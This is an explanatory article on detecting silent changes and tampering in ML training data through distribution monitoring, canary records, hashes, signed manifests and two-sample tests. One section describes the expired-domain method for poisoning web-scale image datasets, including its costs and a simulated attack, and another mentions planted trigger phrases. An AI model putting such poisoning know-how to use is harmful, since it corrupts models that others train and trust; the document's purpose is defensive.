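# Detecting silent changes in training data with distribution monitoring and canary samples

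## What silent changes in training data are and why they go unnoticed

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training data, such as web pages, purchases, medical images or messages, often paired with a label that gives the right answer. In most organisations, this data keeps arriving in batches (a day's records or a new version of a dataset, for example), and engineers retrain their models on the latest of it. A silent change is a change in training data that raises no error and that nobody records where users of the data would see it. For example, the unit of a measurement may change, a block of records may vanish, or labels may flip. The training program still finishes and produces a model. The two main ways for engineers to notice such changes are to compare the distribution of each new batch with that of earlier data they trust, and to plant records with known content and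 check later that they are still intact.

### A document's age, first in days and then in hours

The usual example comes from web search. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a program at Google that filled in an "age" field for web documents. The program switched from days to hours, so the age of a 30-day-old page changed from 30 to 720. Nothing crashed, because 720 is also a valid number.

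Engineers often cap extreme values before training so that a few outliers do not dominate. If a page's age switches from days to hours, a cap chosen for days will clip almost every value. Almost every page then has the same age, and the field is no longer useful to the model. *Data Management Challenges in Production Machine Learning*, a 2017 tutorial by Polyzotis, Roy and colleagues at Google, describes this case and includes a sample alert that "age" is "being cropped in 99.99% of the examples". The slides present the switch as a "What if...", but Tu and colleagues credit the same tutorial and call it a real incident. It is safest to treat it as an illustration from people who ran such systems.

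Missing values can also go unnoticed. In another Google case that Tu and colleagues describe, a network outage caused an unusual number of time-outs in one program's requests to another, and the column that the first program was filling ended up with far more nulls (empty values) than before. In a similar example from Polyzotis and colleagues, an engineer cleans up the code behind one feature, but the new version is incompatible with another program and the feature becomes −1. Because −1 is a valid number, the training job again accepts it.

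Published accounts of a change in locale codes, the short strings that stand for a language and region, differ slightly from the sources they cite. Tu and colleagues say that a column at Amazon went from "en-gb" to "en-GB" over time. The Amazon paper they cite, *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018), reports only that both spellings appeared in a sample of 5,180 Twitter users, where the researchers found them by looking through the column by hand. *Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) describes a change from "en-us" to "en-US" and credits the Google tutorial, whose slides use country codes instead.

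The tutorial's example shows the mechanism, which is the same in every version. Monday's data contains the country codes "US", "IN", "BR" and "CN". On Tuesday "us", "in", "br" and "cn" also appear, and by Thursday the uppercase codes are rare. A person would read "us" as the United States, but for a model that treats each string as its own category, "us" is a new category, and what the model learned about "US" applies to fewer and fewer records.

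### Where changes enter and what they do to records

A data pipeline is the chain of programs and people that turns raw events into a trained model. The first step is collection. Schelter and colleagues imagine a video service whose streaming machines write log files with the device, session length, customer and location. Cleaning programs then drop duplicates, convert units, fill gaps and cap extreme values. Next, annotators label the data with the right answers, or a later event supplies them, such as the customer watching the film or not. The results are stored in tables or files that other teams copy and join to their own. Finally, the model is trained on some of the stored data.

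A fault in the data a live model receives today can become a fault in the data the next model learns from. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens at Meta, where the pipeline logs every prediction and its features to a table, and a job retrains the model on the newest part of that table every several hours or days. One pipeline's output is also frequently another's input, so the engineer who changes a unit may never have heard of the team whose model depends on it. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* notes that the symptom of a pipeline failure usually appears several steps downstream of the cause.

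Wherever it enters, a change adds records, deletes them, alters their contents or relabels them. The age, null and locale cases are all alterations. A job that fails halfway and runs again may add the same day's records twice. Relabelling changes only the answer attached to an input, as when annotators receive a revised guideline or a script reads a file in which 0 and 1 have been swapped.

Deletions are hard to notice because they leave no bad record to find. While testing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic saw that they would often comply when a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) asked for harmful behaviour. *notes on claude 4 system card* quotes the company as saying that it then discovered it had "mistakenly omitted the only finetuning dataset that included harmful system prompts". Anthropic did not think the omission was the only cause,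 but it found the gap only after the finished models behaved oddly.

### Drift and tampering

Drift is an unintended change in the data's distribution over time. For example, customers buy different things in December, a sensor ages, or a website attracts younger visitors. Bugs also count as drift, and so does the change to the age field, because even if an engineer chose hours on purpose, no one intended to change what the ranking model learned.

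Tampering means deliberately adding, deleting, altering or relabelling data without permission. It is called poisoning when the aim is to change how the trained model behaves, and it can work with very few documents. A flipped label looks the same whether a tired annotator or a saboteur flipped it, so nobody can tell the motive from the record alone. Drift occurs regardless of which checks are in place, but a person who knows which statistics a team monitors can choose changes that leave those statistics the same.

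### Input shift, label shift and concept shift

Statisticians describe a batch by its joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with label y. It can be split up in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

The bar means "given", so p(y | x) is how often a particular input x has label y, while p(x | y) is how often input x appears among records with label y.

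Either factor of the joint distribution p(x, y) can change while the other stays the same. In an input shift, often called covariate shift in the literature, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not, so the mix of inputs is different but each input would still get the same label. In a label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not, so one class becomes more common while its members look the same as before. In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input now goes with a different label.

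For example, a spam filter might check only whether a message contains a link. The first row below is a reference batch of earlier data that the team trusts. The other three rows are possible later batches of 1,000 messages each.

| Batch | Link, spam | Link, not spam | No link, spam | No link, not spam | Share with links | Share spam | Spam among messages with links | Links among spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
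| Reference | 380 | 120 | 20 | 480 | 50% | 40% | 76% | 95% |
| Input shift | 570 | 180 | 10 | 240 | 75% | 58% | 76% | 98% |
| Label shift | 190 | 160 | 10 | 640 | 35% | 20% | 54% | 95% |
| Concept shift | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400 | 50% | 40% | 60% | 75% |

In the input-shift row, the share of spam rises from 40% to 58% because more messages contain links, and messages with links are more likely to be spam. The relation between links and spam has not changed. A team that tracks only the share of spam could easily mistake this for a label shift.

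In the concept-shift row, somebody has flipped 16% of the labels: 80 spam messages with links are now labeled harmless, and 80 harmless messages without links are now labeled spam. This change is troubling because half the messages still contain links and 40% are still labeled spam, so it can be detected only by checking the inputs and labels together.

A real change can fall into more than one row. When page ages switch from days to hours, p(x) changes because the numbers are larger. p(y | x) also changes, because an age of 30 used to mean a month-old page and now means one from yesterday.

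### Why the usual checks pass

Most pipelines check their data. The most common check compares each record with a schema, a list of the columns that should exist and the type and range of value allowed in each. This catches a word where a number belongs, but misses a wrong number within the allowed range. Schelter and colleagues distinguish syntactic accuracy (the column allows the value) from semantic accuracy (the value is true). If a product is red, "blue" in its colour column passes the first test and fails the second, whereas "XL" fails both. Most silent changes produce values like "blue", which are allowed but false. A file hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's exact contents, doesn't help much with arriving data either, because each new batch is supposed to differ from the last.

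The model's own test can also miss errors that the schema misses. Before training, engineers hold out part of the data, and afterwards they measure how well the model does on it. At Meta, the held-out part is a small slice of the same recent data, so, as Shankar and colleagues point out, it is likely to be corrupted in the same way, and the retrained model passes.

In the spam filter's reference batch, the rule "a link means spam" is right for 380 + 480 = 860 messages in 1,000. If a script swaps every label, a model trained on the swapped data learns the opposite rule and still scores 86% on held-out messages, because their labels are swapped too. On correctly labelled mail it would score 14%. Held-out testing might reveal the 160 flipped labels in the table, since they would lower the best achievable score to 70%, but it misses a change consistent enough for the model to learn. It can also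 miss deletions, because records that vanished before the split are absent from the test set too.

A test set frozen before the change does not contain the corruption, but it slowly becomes less like the data the model receives in use.

Fixing the source of bad data can also make a model perform worse. Shankar and colleagues imagine a release of the Facebook app in which the sound does not work. The features that record sound become wrong, and the news-feed model retrains on them. When engineers fix the sound, the model's performance drops again because it has learned from the broken version. Bugs like this often take longer to find and fix than the time between retrainings.

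Live performance is a weak signal of these changes. Labels for real predictions arrive late or never, which Shankar and Parameswaran list alongside silent failures as a reason deployed models are hard to sustain. The losses can also be small enough to pass for ordinary variation. Tu and colleagues mention a data fault in Google's app store whose repair raised the rate of app installations by 2%. That amounts to many installations, but a drop of that size would be hard to spot on a chart. Some faults are also harmless. Accuracy usually stays the same when an unimportant feature breaks, so engineers learn not to investigate every anomaly.

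*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that 19 of 36 AI incidents with verifiable public sources (53%) set off no monitoring alert. People learned of them through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. None of the infrastructure failures in the collection were silent in this way, which makes sense, since a server that goes down produces errors that standard alerts pick up. The sample is small and covers much more than training data, so the 53% is a rough indication at best.

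### What it means for a check to fire

Any check on arriving data has to allow for chance. Suppose that half of all messages normally contain a link, and a new batch of 1,000 has 530 that do. If nothing has changed, luck alone produces a gap of 30 or more, in one direction or the other, about 6% of the time. That 6% is the p-value: the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, given that nothing has changed. (It is often misread as the probability that nothing has changed, which is a different quantity.)

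A team then picks a threshold for raising an alarm. If the alarm goes off whenever the p-value is below 5%, the false-alarm rate is roughly one unchanged batch in twenty. The check's power is how often it raises the alarm when a change of a given kind and size has happened. With batches of 1,000 and the 5% threshold, a rise in the share of links from 50% to 55% triggers the alarm about 88% of the time. A rise to 51% triggers it about 9% of the time, only slightly more often than when nothing has changed.

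A check that did not fire is therefore little evidence that the data is unchanged, unless we know the check's power to detect the change we are worried about. More data raises that power, but it also makes the check flag more changes that don't matter. In a batch of 100,000, the check would almost always detect the rise to 51%, whether or not the rise was important, and Polyzotis and colleagues warn that statistically significant differences from one day to the next are common in big data.

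A team that tests 300 columns a day at a 5% false-alarm rate can also expect 15 false alarms daily. Tu and colleagues aim for a rate of 0.01%, which would bring that down to about one a month. But the lower rate reduces the test's power, so the spam filter's check would catch the rise to 55% only about 23% of the time.

### What a monitor observes and what a canary observes

A distribution monitor computes statistics over a whole batch, such as the share of nulls, the average age or the frequency of each label, and compares them with those of a reference batch. The team does not need to know in advance what might go wrong, but the monitor can detect a change only if it moves one of these statistics by more than chance would, and altering 20 records in a million generally will not. A canary record is a single record with known content that the team plants in the data and later looks up to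 check that it is still there, with its contents intact and its label still attached. Chance hardly affects this check, so if a planted age of 30 comes back as 720, something rewrote it. But a canary gives direct evidence only about itself, so the canaries will not reveal a change that misses all of them.

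## Keeping a reference copy and choosing what to measure

Monitors and canaries both compare data with an earlier state, so someone has to keep a record of that state. What to keep depends on whether the data should change. Version 3 of a labelled dataset, a frozen test set and last March's logs should never change, so any difference is worth investigating. Today's logs should differ from yesterday's, so the team has to decide which earlier data to compare them with and what to measure.

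### Hashes for data that should not change

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. The same bytes always give the same number, a change to one byte gives a completely different one, and finding a second file with the same number is infeasible. A team computes and stores the hash when it releases a dataset, then recomputes it before each training run and compares the two.

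If the current data and the reference copy have different hashes, the bytes have changed. This check needs no statistics, but it doesn't show what changed or how much. Saving a table with its rows in another order changes the hash as completely as flipping every label. Hashing each record separately narrows the search, provided the team checks the list of hashes against the data to find deleted records and the data against the list to find added ones.

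A looser fingerprint can estimate the size of a change. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025), a tool from a security company, hashes every record and then reduces the set of hashes to a MinHash signature, a short list of numbers. Each number is the smallest value that one particular hash function gives over the whole set. Datasets A and B agree on any one of these numbers with probability

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

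which is the share of their combined records that both contain, so the fraction of matching numbers estimates that share. If a new version replaces a tenth of a million records, the share is 900,000 / 1,100,000, or 82%. If a saboteur alters 20 records, it is 99.996%, and a signature of 128 numbers would come out identical more than 99% of the time. MinHash is useful for tracking versions, but it can't replace the exact hash.

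### Signed manifests and append-only logs

A hash stored beside the data protects only against accidents, because anyone who can overwrite the data can overwrite the hash too. A digital signature also protects against deliberate changes, because the publisher signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Publishers of large datasets sign a manifest, a list of all the files with the hash of each, because signing every file separately would be clumsy and would not reveal a missing file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format in which one signature covers the whole manifest. To verify a download, the software first checks the signature on the manifest, then recomputes every file's hash and compares it with the signed one. The format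 grew out of work on signing models. Datasets were still a future goal when Google (2025) announced version 1.0 of the signing library in April 2025, but the specification published that June allows them in the same bundle as a model's weights.

A valid signature shows that the key holder signed this list, but not that the list is the latest one or that the publisher gave everyone the same list. An insider with the key can also sign an altered version. An append-only log addresses these problems by making every release public and permanent. However, readers may also distrust the log's keeper, who could add an entry and later remove it, as *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) points out.

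The usual answer is a hash tree. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* works through a log of three records with hashes A, B and D. Hashing A and B together gives C, and hashing C and D together gives E, the tree head, which the keeper publishes. To confirm that record 2 is in the log, a reader computes its hash, B, asks the keeper for A and D, recomputes E and compares it with the published head. The keeper cannot alter any record without changing E. The number of hashes needed for this check grows with the logarithm of the log's length, so a log of a million records requires about 20. A reader who saved an old tree head can also ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the longer log still contains the old one unchanged.

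For a dataset, each log record would be the manifest of one release. If somebody quietly reissued version 3, the new manifest would either appear as a new entry or be missing from the log, and users could notice either case.

### The 2025 joint guidance

The US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The report recommends signing the original data and having whoever revises it sign the revision. The history should go into a signed, append-only database, where a cropped or resized image becomes a new entry and the old one stays. Whoever starts a training run should first verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

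The guidance is weaker on telling drift from tampering. The agencies suggest that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. But their own examples of drift include an abrupt switch from miles to kilometres, and an attacker can alter the data slowly.

### Datasets that are lists of links

Hashing is easiest when one organisation holds the files. Many image datasets are instead lists of web links with captions, because the maintainers cannot afford to host the images or lack the right to. Each user downloads the images from the original websites, often years after the maintainers looked at them.

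Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply someone could exploit the delay. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture at the old address, under the old caption. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% (about 40,000) of the roughly 400 million image links in LAION-400M, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05%. The researchers simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy, and the model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture as they intended 60% of the time.

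New datasets have the same weakness. Collecting the links for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out in August 2022, domains hosting 0.1% of its images could already be bought for less than $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some expired domains and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

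They also looked for signs that somebody had already done it, by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one such domain in CC3M, an older dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the originals, using a comparison that tolerates small edits. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found no attack in LAION-400M either.

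The proposed remedy is for maintainers to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image and for users to discard any image that doesn't match. But this also discards many harmless images. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the rest. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same under small edits, would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image whose hash matches the original's.

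Six of the datasets added SHA-256 hashes as a defence after Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers. The most popular download tool, *img2dataset*, accounted for about three quarters of the requests the researchers logged. According to its PyPI page, it computes a hash for each image by default but compares it with the published one only if the user asks. The page recommends the comparison to anyone who wants "to be extra safe" and warns that some mismatching images are still good. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

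Some datasets are still released as lists of links. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding one of them, Incidents1M, which contains disaster photographs. Some links were dead, and some downloads were error pages saved as images. The download program rejects incomplete files and keeps trying links until it has exactly 100,000 intact images. These checks are useful, but an intact image may not be the one the annotators labelled. Because the total is fixed, the image count also doesn't show how many links have died, so the program should record how many links it tried.

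Maintainers who have the right to host the images can avoid most of this by keeping their own copies. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset of public-domain images that its maintainers archive themselves, because other people can change the content at an open-web link.

Checking data against stored hashes cannot reveal problems that were already there when the hashes were computed. LAION (2024), the non-profit organisation that made LAION-400M, hashed the images in its larger LAION-5B dataset in early 2023, in response to Carlini and colleagues. That December, a Stanford researcher reported that the dataset contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION later removed 2,236 links, which is an upper limit because many were probably dead. The images were already there when LAION computed the hashes, so a check would have passed them. The hashes did help with the clean-up,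 because LAION could match them against child-protection organisations' lists of known illegal images without opening any links.

The date of a hash matters because a hash can only reveal changes made after it was computed. Carlini and colleagues found that about 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed within five months of release, by a sensitive measure of image similarity. A maintainer who hashed them at that point would have certified the changed versions. Raw web crawls are uncurated, so they have no original to hash. For these, the agencies suggest trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites.

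### Public datasets edited without a change log

Official data can change without notice too. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), a short study in *The Lancet*, describes a Department of Veterans Affairs dataset on health-care use in 2021. It stayed unchanged from its publication in 2022 until March 5, 2025, when someone renamed its "gender" column "sex" and made the same substitution in the title and description. The change log was still empty on May 1.

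The two researchers compared 232 federal health datasets with earlier copies held by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages. They left out datasets that agencies update regularly (Euronews, 2025), so the remaining data should have stayed the same. According to a passage quoted in *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), a post on a forum for users of federal data, agencies had substantially altered 114 of the 232 (49%). In 106 cases they changed "gender" to "sex", and only 15 of the 114 altered datasets had any note of the change. The agencies did not explain the edits, which followed a presidential directive of January 20 to use "sex" instead of "gender".

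Whether an edit like this is an error depends on what the survey originally asked. According to *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (The Journalist's Resource, 2025), a quarter of the altered datasets had used both terms for the same data, so the new word made their descriptions more consistent. In others, the column may now be labeled as something that nobody measured. Distribution monitoring would miss the change if the values stayed the same, so the hash has to cover the column names and documentation as well as the table.

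The researchers compared words, not numbers, so the study cannot show whether any figures changed. They were also limited to datasets that the Internet Archive had a copy of, which is a good reason to keep one's own copy. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* call it good practice for maintainers to explain modifications and provide both the modified and unmodified data.

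### Choosing a reference for data that should change

When every batch is supposed to contain new data, the team compares each batch's distribution with that of a reference. The main options for the reference are a fixed batch that someone has inspected, the previous batch, a rolling window of recent batches, and the batch from exactly a week earlier.

Suppose the share of messages with links in the spam filter's data rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, from 50% to 60% over 100 days. With 1,000 messages a day, a difference has to reach about 3 percentage points before we can distinguish it from chance variation.

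| Reference | Gap on day 100 | After a sudden, lasting fault | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batch | 10 points | Alarms until someone fixes the fault or replaces the reference | A new fault, once the team expects the alarm |
| Previous day | 0.1 points | One alarm | Slow drift, and any fault after its first day |
| Previous 28 days | About 1.5 points | Alarms that fade as faulty days fill the window | Slow drift, and old faults |
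| Same weekday last week | 0.7 points | A week of alarms | Slow drift, and faults that recur every week |

Only the fixed batch makes the slow rise obvious, but it also goes out of date, and by December it may raise an alarm every day over changes everyone already knows about. The same-weekday reference handles regular cycles. Tu and colleagues point out that online traffic varies with the hour of the day and the day of the week. If people send fewer links on Sundays, comparing each day with the one before will raise an alarm on Sunday and again on Monday. If all the days are pooled into one window, the normal range has to be wide enough to include Sundays, so a Tuesday with as few links as a Sunday raises no alarm. Matching weekdays avoids both problems, but eight weeks of history contain only eight Mondays, and a job that fails every Sunday will look normal by the second week.

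Keeping both a fixed reference and a rolling one is usually worthwhile, because the fixed reference catches slow drift and the rolling one catches sudden faults that older changes could hide. A batch should enter the rolling reference only after it has passed the checks or a person has approved it. Otherwise, an uncorrected fault becomes the standard for later batches. The team should also hash and sign the fixed reference, because anyone who can edit it can make a bad batch look normal.

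### What to record for each batch

Storing every batch in full may be too expensive, or privacy rules may forbid it. A summary of each column takes little space and lets the team compare batches long after the raw data is gone. The table lists a reasonable minimum set of measurements and the kind of change each would reveal.

| Measurement | Change it would reveal | Change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
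| Row count | Half a day's records vanish | Half vanish and the other half arrive twice |
| Distinct record IDs | A job runs twice and repeats its records | Altered contents under the same IDs |
| Null rate | A network outage leaves a column empty | A program writes −1 in place of the missing value |
| Distinct values, and the share of the commonest | "us" appears beside "US", or most values become −1 | Two categories of similar size trade names |
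| Quantiles, such as the 1st, 50th and 99th percentiles | The median age goes from 30 to 720 | A few altered records |
| Label counts | One class doubles in frequency | Equal numbers of labels flip in each direction |

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data falls. Quantiles are more informative than the average alone, which a single absurd value can shift. Engineers should record them before capping extreme values, because capping would remove most of the difference between values measured in days and values measured in hours. For text columns, Tu and colleagues also list average string length and counts of digits and punctuation marks. If prices changed from "1,000" to "1000", the average length and the punctuation count would both fall.

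In some pipelines, the row count alone is almost enough to detect a problem. Tu and colleagues imagine a table that has had exactly 50 rows, one for each US state, in every run. If a new run produces only 10, something is wrong. In other pipelines, the row count varies so much that it is nearly useless.

Column-by-column summaries miss a concept shift like the one in the spam filter's data, but counting labels separately for messages with and without links would reveal it. The team cannot do this for every pair of columns, so it has to choose the few inputs that most affect the model's predictions.

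Adding more measurements eventually stops helping. In *Metric Hub*, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) collected 60 data-quality metrics for medical AI and concluded that computing all of them for one application would be neither efficient nor informative. They urge teams to record why they chose each metric, its settings and threshold, and how often they will check it. An engineer who inherits a monitor needs those notes to tell whether a measurement was left out deliberately or by mistake.

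### Extra measurements for text

A table of web pages or chat transcripts may have only one important column, the text, and a null rate says little about it. Teams that train language models can record the following as well:

- **Source mix:** the number of documents and words from each source. The list should include every source that the team expects, so that a missing one appears as a zero. A list like this might have caught the fine-tuning dataset that Anthropic left out by mistake.
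- **Language and length:** the share of each language, and quantiles of document length. A program usually identifies the language, so an update to that program can look like a change in the data.
- **Duplication:** the share of documents that are exact or near copies of others.
- **Rare strings:** sequences of words that were absent from the reference batch but occur in many new documents. These can come from a broken template, a spam campaign or a planted trigger phrase.
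- **Embedding clusters:** the share of documents on each broad topic.

Duplication should be measured on the content the model will receive. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines datasets of pictures made from the bytes of malicious programs. In one set of 1.3 million pictures, every program had a different file hash, yet 15.6% of the pictures were duplicates. In a simple random split, 14.2% of the test pictures were pixel-identical to training pictures. Web pages can have the same problem if two files differ only in a date or an advertisement. Hashing the pages after removing such parts finds exact copies, and applying MinHash to each document's word sequences finds near copies.

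To build embedding clusters, an engineer uses a model to turn each reference document into a list of numbers (its embedding), so documents on similar subjects get similar lists. A clustering program then groups them, and the engineer saves the centre of each group. The team assigns each new document to the nearest saved centre, then records the share of documents in each group and their typical distance from the centre. The embedding model and the centres have to stay fixed. If the program clusters every batch afresh, group 7 may be cookery one day and football the next. A few hundred poisoned documents among millions would barely change these shares, but a distinctive phrase that appeared in every poisoned document would stand out among the rare strings.

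### Declaring what the data should look like

Engineers can turn some of these measurements into rules that a program enforces on every batch. Two widely used tools for this are Amazon's Deequ and Google's TensorFlow Data Validation. In Deequ, checks for the web documents from the age example could look like this:

```scala
Check(CheckLevel.Error, "web documents")
  .isUnique("document_id")
  .isComplete("age")
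  .isNonNegative("age")
  .isContainedIn("country", Array("US", "IN", "BR", "CN"))
  .hasApproxQuantile("age", 0.5, _ <= 100)
```

The rules require that no document ID repeats, that every document has an age, that no age is negative, that the country is one of the four listed, and that the median age is at most 100. An age of −1 breaks the third rule, and a country of "us" breaks the fourth. If the ages change from days to hours, only the median rule catches it. An engineer would have to think of that rule in advance and know roughly how old the documents are.

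Tu and colleagues write rules of this kind as θₗ ≤ M(C) ≤ θᵤ, where M is a measurement, C is a column of the new batch, and the two thetas are the lowest and highest values allowed. Other rules also need a reference batch C′ and take the form θₗ ≤ M(C, C′) ≤ θᵤ. In their example from TensorFlow Data Validation, M is the largest change in any one value's share of a "payment_type" column, and the limit is 0.01. If cash payments went from 40% in the reference batch to 42% in the new one, the change of 0.02 would break the rule, even though every payment type was still valid.

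Declared checks are laborious to write. Large companies run thousands of pipelines whose tables can have hundreds of columns, and Tu and colleagues argue that engineers can't realistically write rules for them one column at a time. Even for a single column, an engineer has to know how the data will vary and which measurement suits it. Handwritten rules make most sense for properties that should hold in every batch, such as unique IDs or a fixed list of labels, while limits on quantities that fluctuate are better derived from past batches. The rules belong in the signed manifest, since loosening one is an easy way to silence an alarm.

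## Testing whether two batches of inputs differ

A team can compare a whole column or a whole set of documents with a reference batch by using a distance or a two-sample test. A distance measures how far apart two distributions are, and a two-sample test gives a p-value for the difference. The team can turn any distance into a test once it knows how large the distance gets by chance. The methods below compare only inputs, so they won't detect a change that affects only the labels.

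### Two columns of numbers

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works with cumulative shares. If F(z) is the share of a batch's values that are at most z, the statistic is the largest gap between the two batches' curves:

KS = max |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|, over all values of z

Suppose the reference batch contains five web pages aged 2, 9, 16, 30 and 45 days, and the new batch has recorded ages of 5, 12, 20, 38 and 720. The last page is 30 days old, but the program recorded its age in hours. We can compute the statistic by hand by sorting all ten values and finding, at each value, the share of each batch at or below it.

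| Value | Batch | Share of reference so far | Share of new batch so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reference | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | New | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9 | Reference | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 12 | New | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 16 | Reference | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 | New | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 30 | Reference | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 38 | New | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 45 | Reference | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 720 | New | 1 | 1 | 0 |

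The largest gap is 0.2, which is the smallest possible for two batches of five different values, so the test detects no difference. If the program had written all five new ages in hours, every new value would be larger than every old one, and the gap would be 1. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten sorted values belong to the new batch, and two of these separate the batches completely. The p-value would therefore be 2/252, or 0.8%.

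For batches of n and m records, the gap must exceed about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)) to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is 0.061 for two batches of 1,000 and 0.0061 for two batches of 100,000. The test takes little more computation than sorting the values, so a team can run it on every numeric column.

According to DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a library of data checks, KS is more sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution than in the tails. The guide recommends the Anderson-Darling test, which gives the tails extra weight, for rare extreme values. For small changes spread over the whole range, it recommends the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps instead of taking the largest. Because KS uses only the largest gap, it can also miss further changes. NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, a set of experiments from a maker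 of monitoring software, shows this with a two-humped distribution. Moving both humps gives the same KS value as moving only the right one.

The Wasserstein-1 distance uses the whole area between the two curves:

W₁ = ∫ |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)| dz

It is also the smallest average distance that values would have to move to turn one batch into the other. In the table, the gap is 0.2 from 2 to 5, 9 to 12, 16 to 20, 30 to 38 and 45 to 720 days. These stretches total 693 days, so the area is 0.2 × 693 = 138.6 days, of which 135 come from the one bad record.

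Wasserstein-1 therefore detects the fault that KS missed, but a genuine 720-day-old page would have had the same effect. When NannyML moved a single data point to more and more extreme values, the Wasserstein distance grew in proportion while the other measures did not change. The company advises against using it for data with extreme outliers, but a team worried about unit errors might prefer it because of this sensitivity. The distance is in the column's own units, which makes it easy to interpret but hard to compare between columns. It has no standard table of p-values, but the permutation method described below can supply a p-value.

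### Two columns of categories

Suppose a reference batch of 1,000 records comes from 500 desktop computers, 400 phones and 100 tablets. In a new batch of the same size, the counts are 450, 400 and 150. Pearson's chi-squared test compares each observed count O with the count E that we would expect if both batches had the same shares:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The sum covers every category in both batches. The pooled data is 47.5% desktop, 40% phone and 12.5% tablet, so the expected counts are 475, 400 and 125 in each batch. Desktops contribute 2 × 25²/475 = 2.6, phones contribute nothing, and tablets contribute 2 × 25²/125 = 10. The total is 12.6, and with three categories (two degrees of freedom) chance alone produces a total at least this large about 0.2% of the time. Desktops and tablets changed by the same number of records, but tablets add nearly four times as much to the total because they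 are rarer.

The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any one category's share:

L∞ = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here p and q are the shares in the two batches, and the distance is 0.05. The payment-type rule in TensorFlow Data Validation uses this measure. Its alerts are easy to act on because they can include the category that changed.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each batch with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

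JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

In the example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0032. It ranges from 0 for identical batches to ln 2, or about 0.69, for batches with no category in common. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, here 0.056. Some tools use base-2 logarithms, which make the divergence range from 0 to 1, so a threshold copied from one tool may be wrong for another.

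The older Kullback-Leibler divergence compares p with q directly and becomes infinite or undefined when a category is missing from one batch, as "us" was on Monday in the country-code example. The population stability index, a common industrial measure, has the same problem. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids it by comparing each batch with the average. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) recommends Jensen-Shannon when some categories are small.

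The divergence can also be used as a test. For two batches of n records each, 4n × JS follows roughly the same distribution as X² when nothing has changed. In the device example it is 12.7, almost identical to the chi-squared result. If the reference is so large that it is effectively fixed, the multiplier is eight times the number of new records. Ba simulated an equivalent test with five categories and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was 5.8% with 100 records per batch and 5.1% with 500, so the approximation is good unless batches are small.

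These measures behave differently as batches grow. NannyML compared a reference split evenly between two categories with new batches split 80 to 20. As the new batches grew from 100 to 1,000 records with the same split, the chi-squared statistic rose while the distances stayed level. A distance is therefore better for judging the size of a change. But distances are larger in small batches even when nothing has changed. Jensen-Shannon also rises with the number of categories, because it adds up many small chance differences.

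Those chance differences can hide a real change. In another of NannyML's experiments, researchers took a column with 200 equally common categories and added extra records to just one. With 7,000 records per batch, Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared hardly distinguished this batch from an unchanged one, but L-infinity clearly separated them. L-infinity can miss a change spread across many categories. If half of the 200 categories vanished and the other half doubled, no category's share would change by more than 0.005, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be 0.22.

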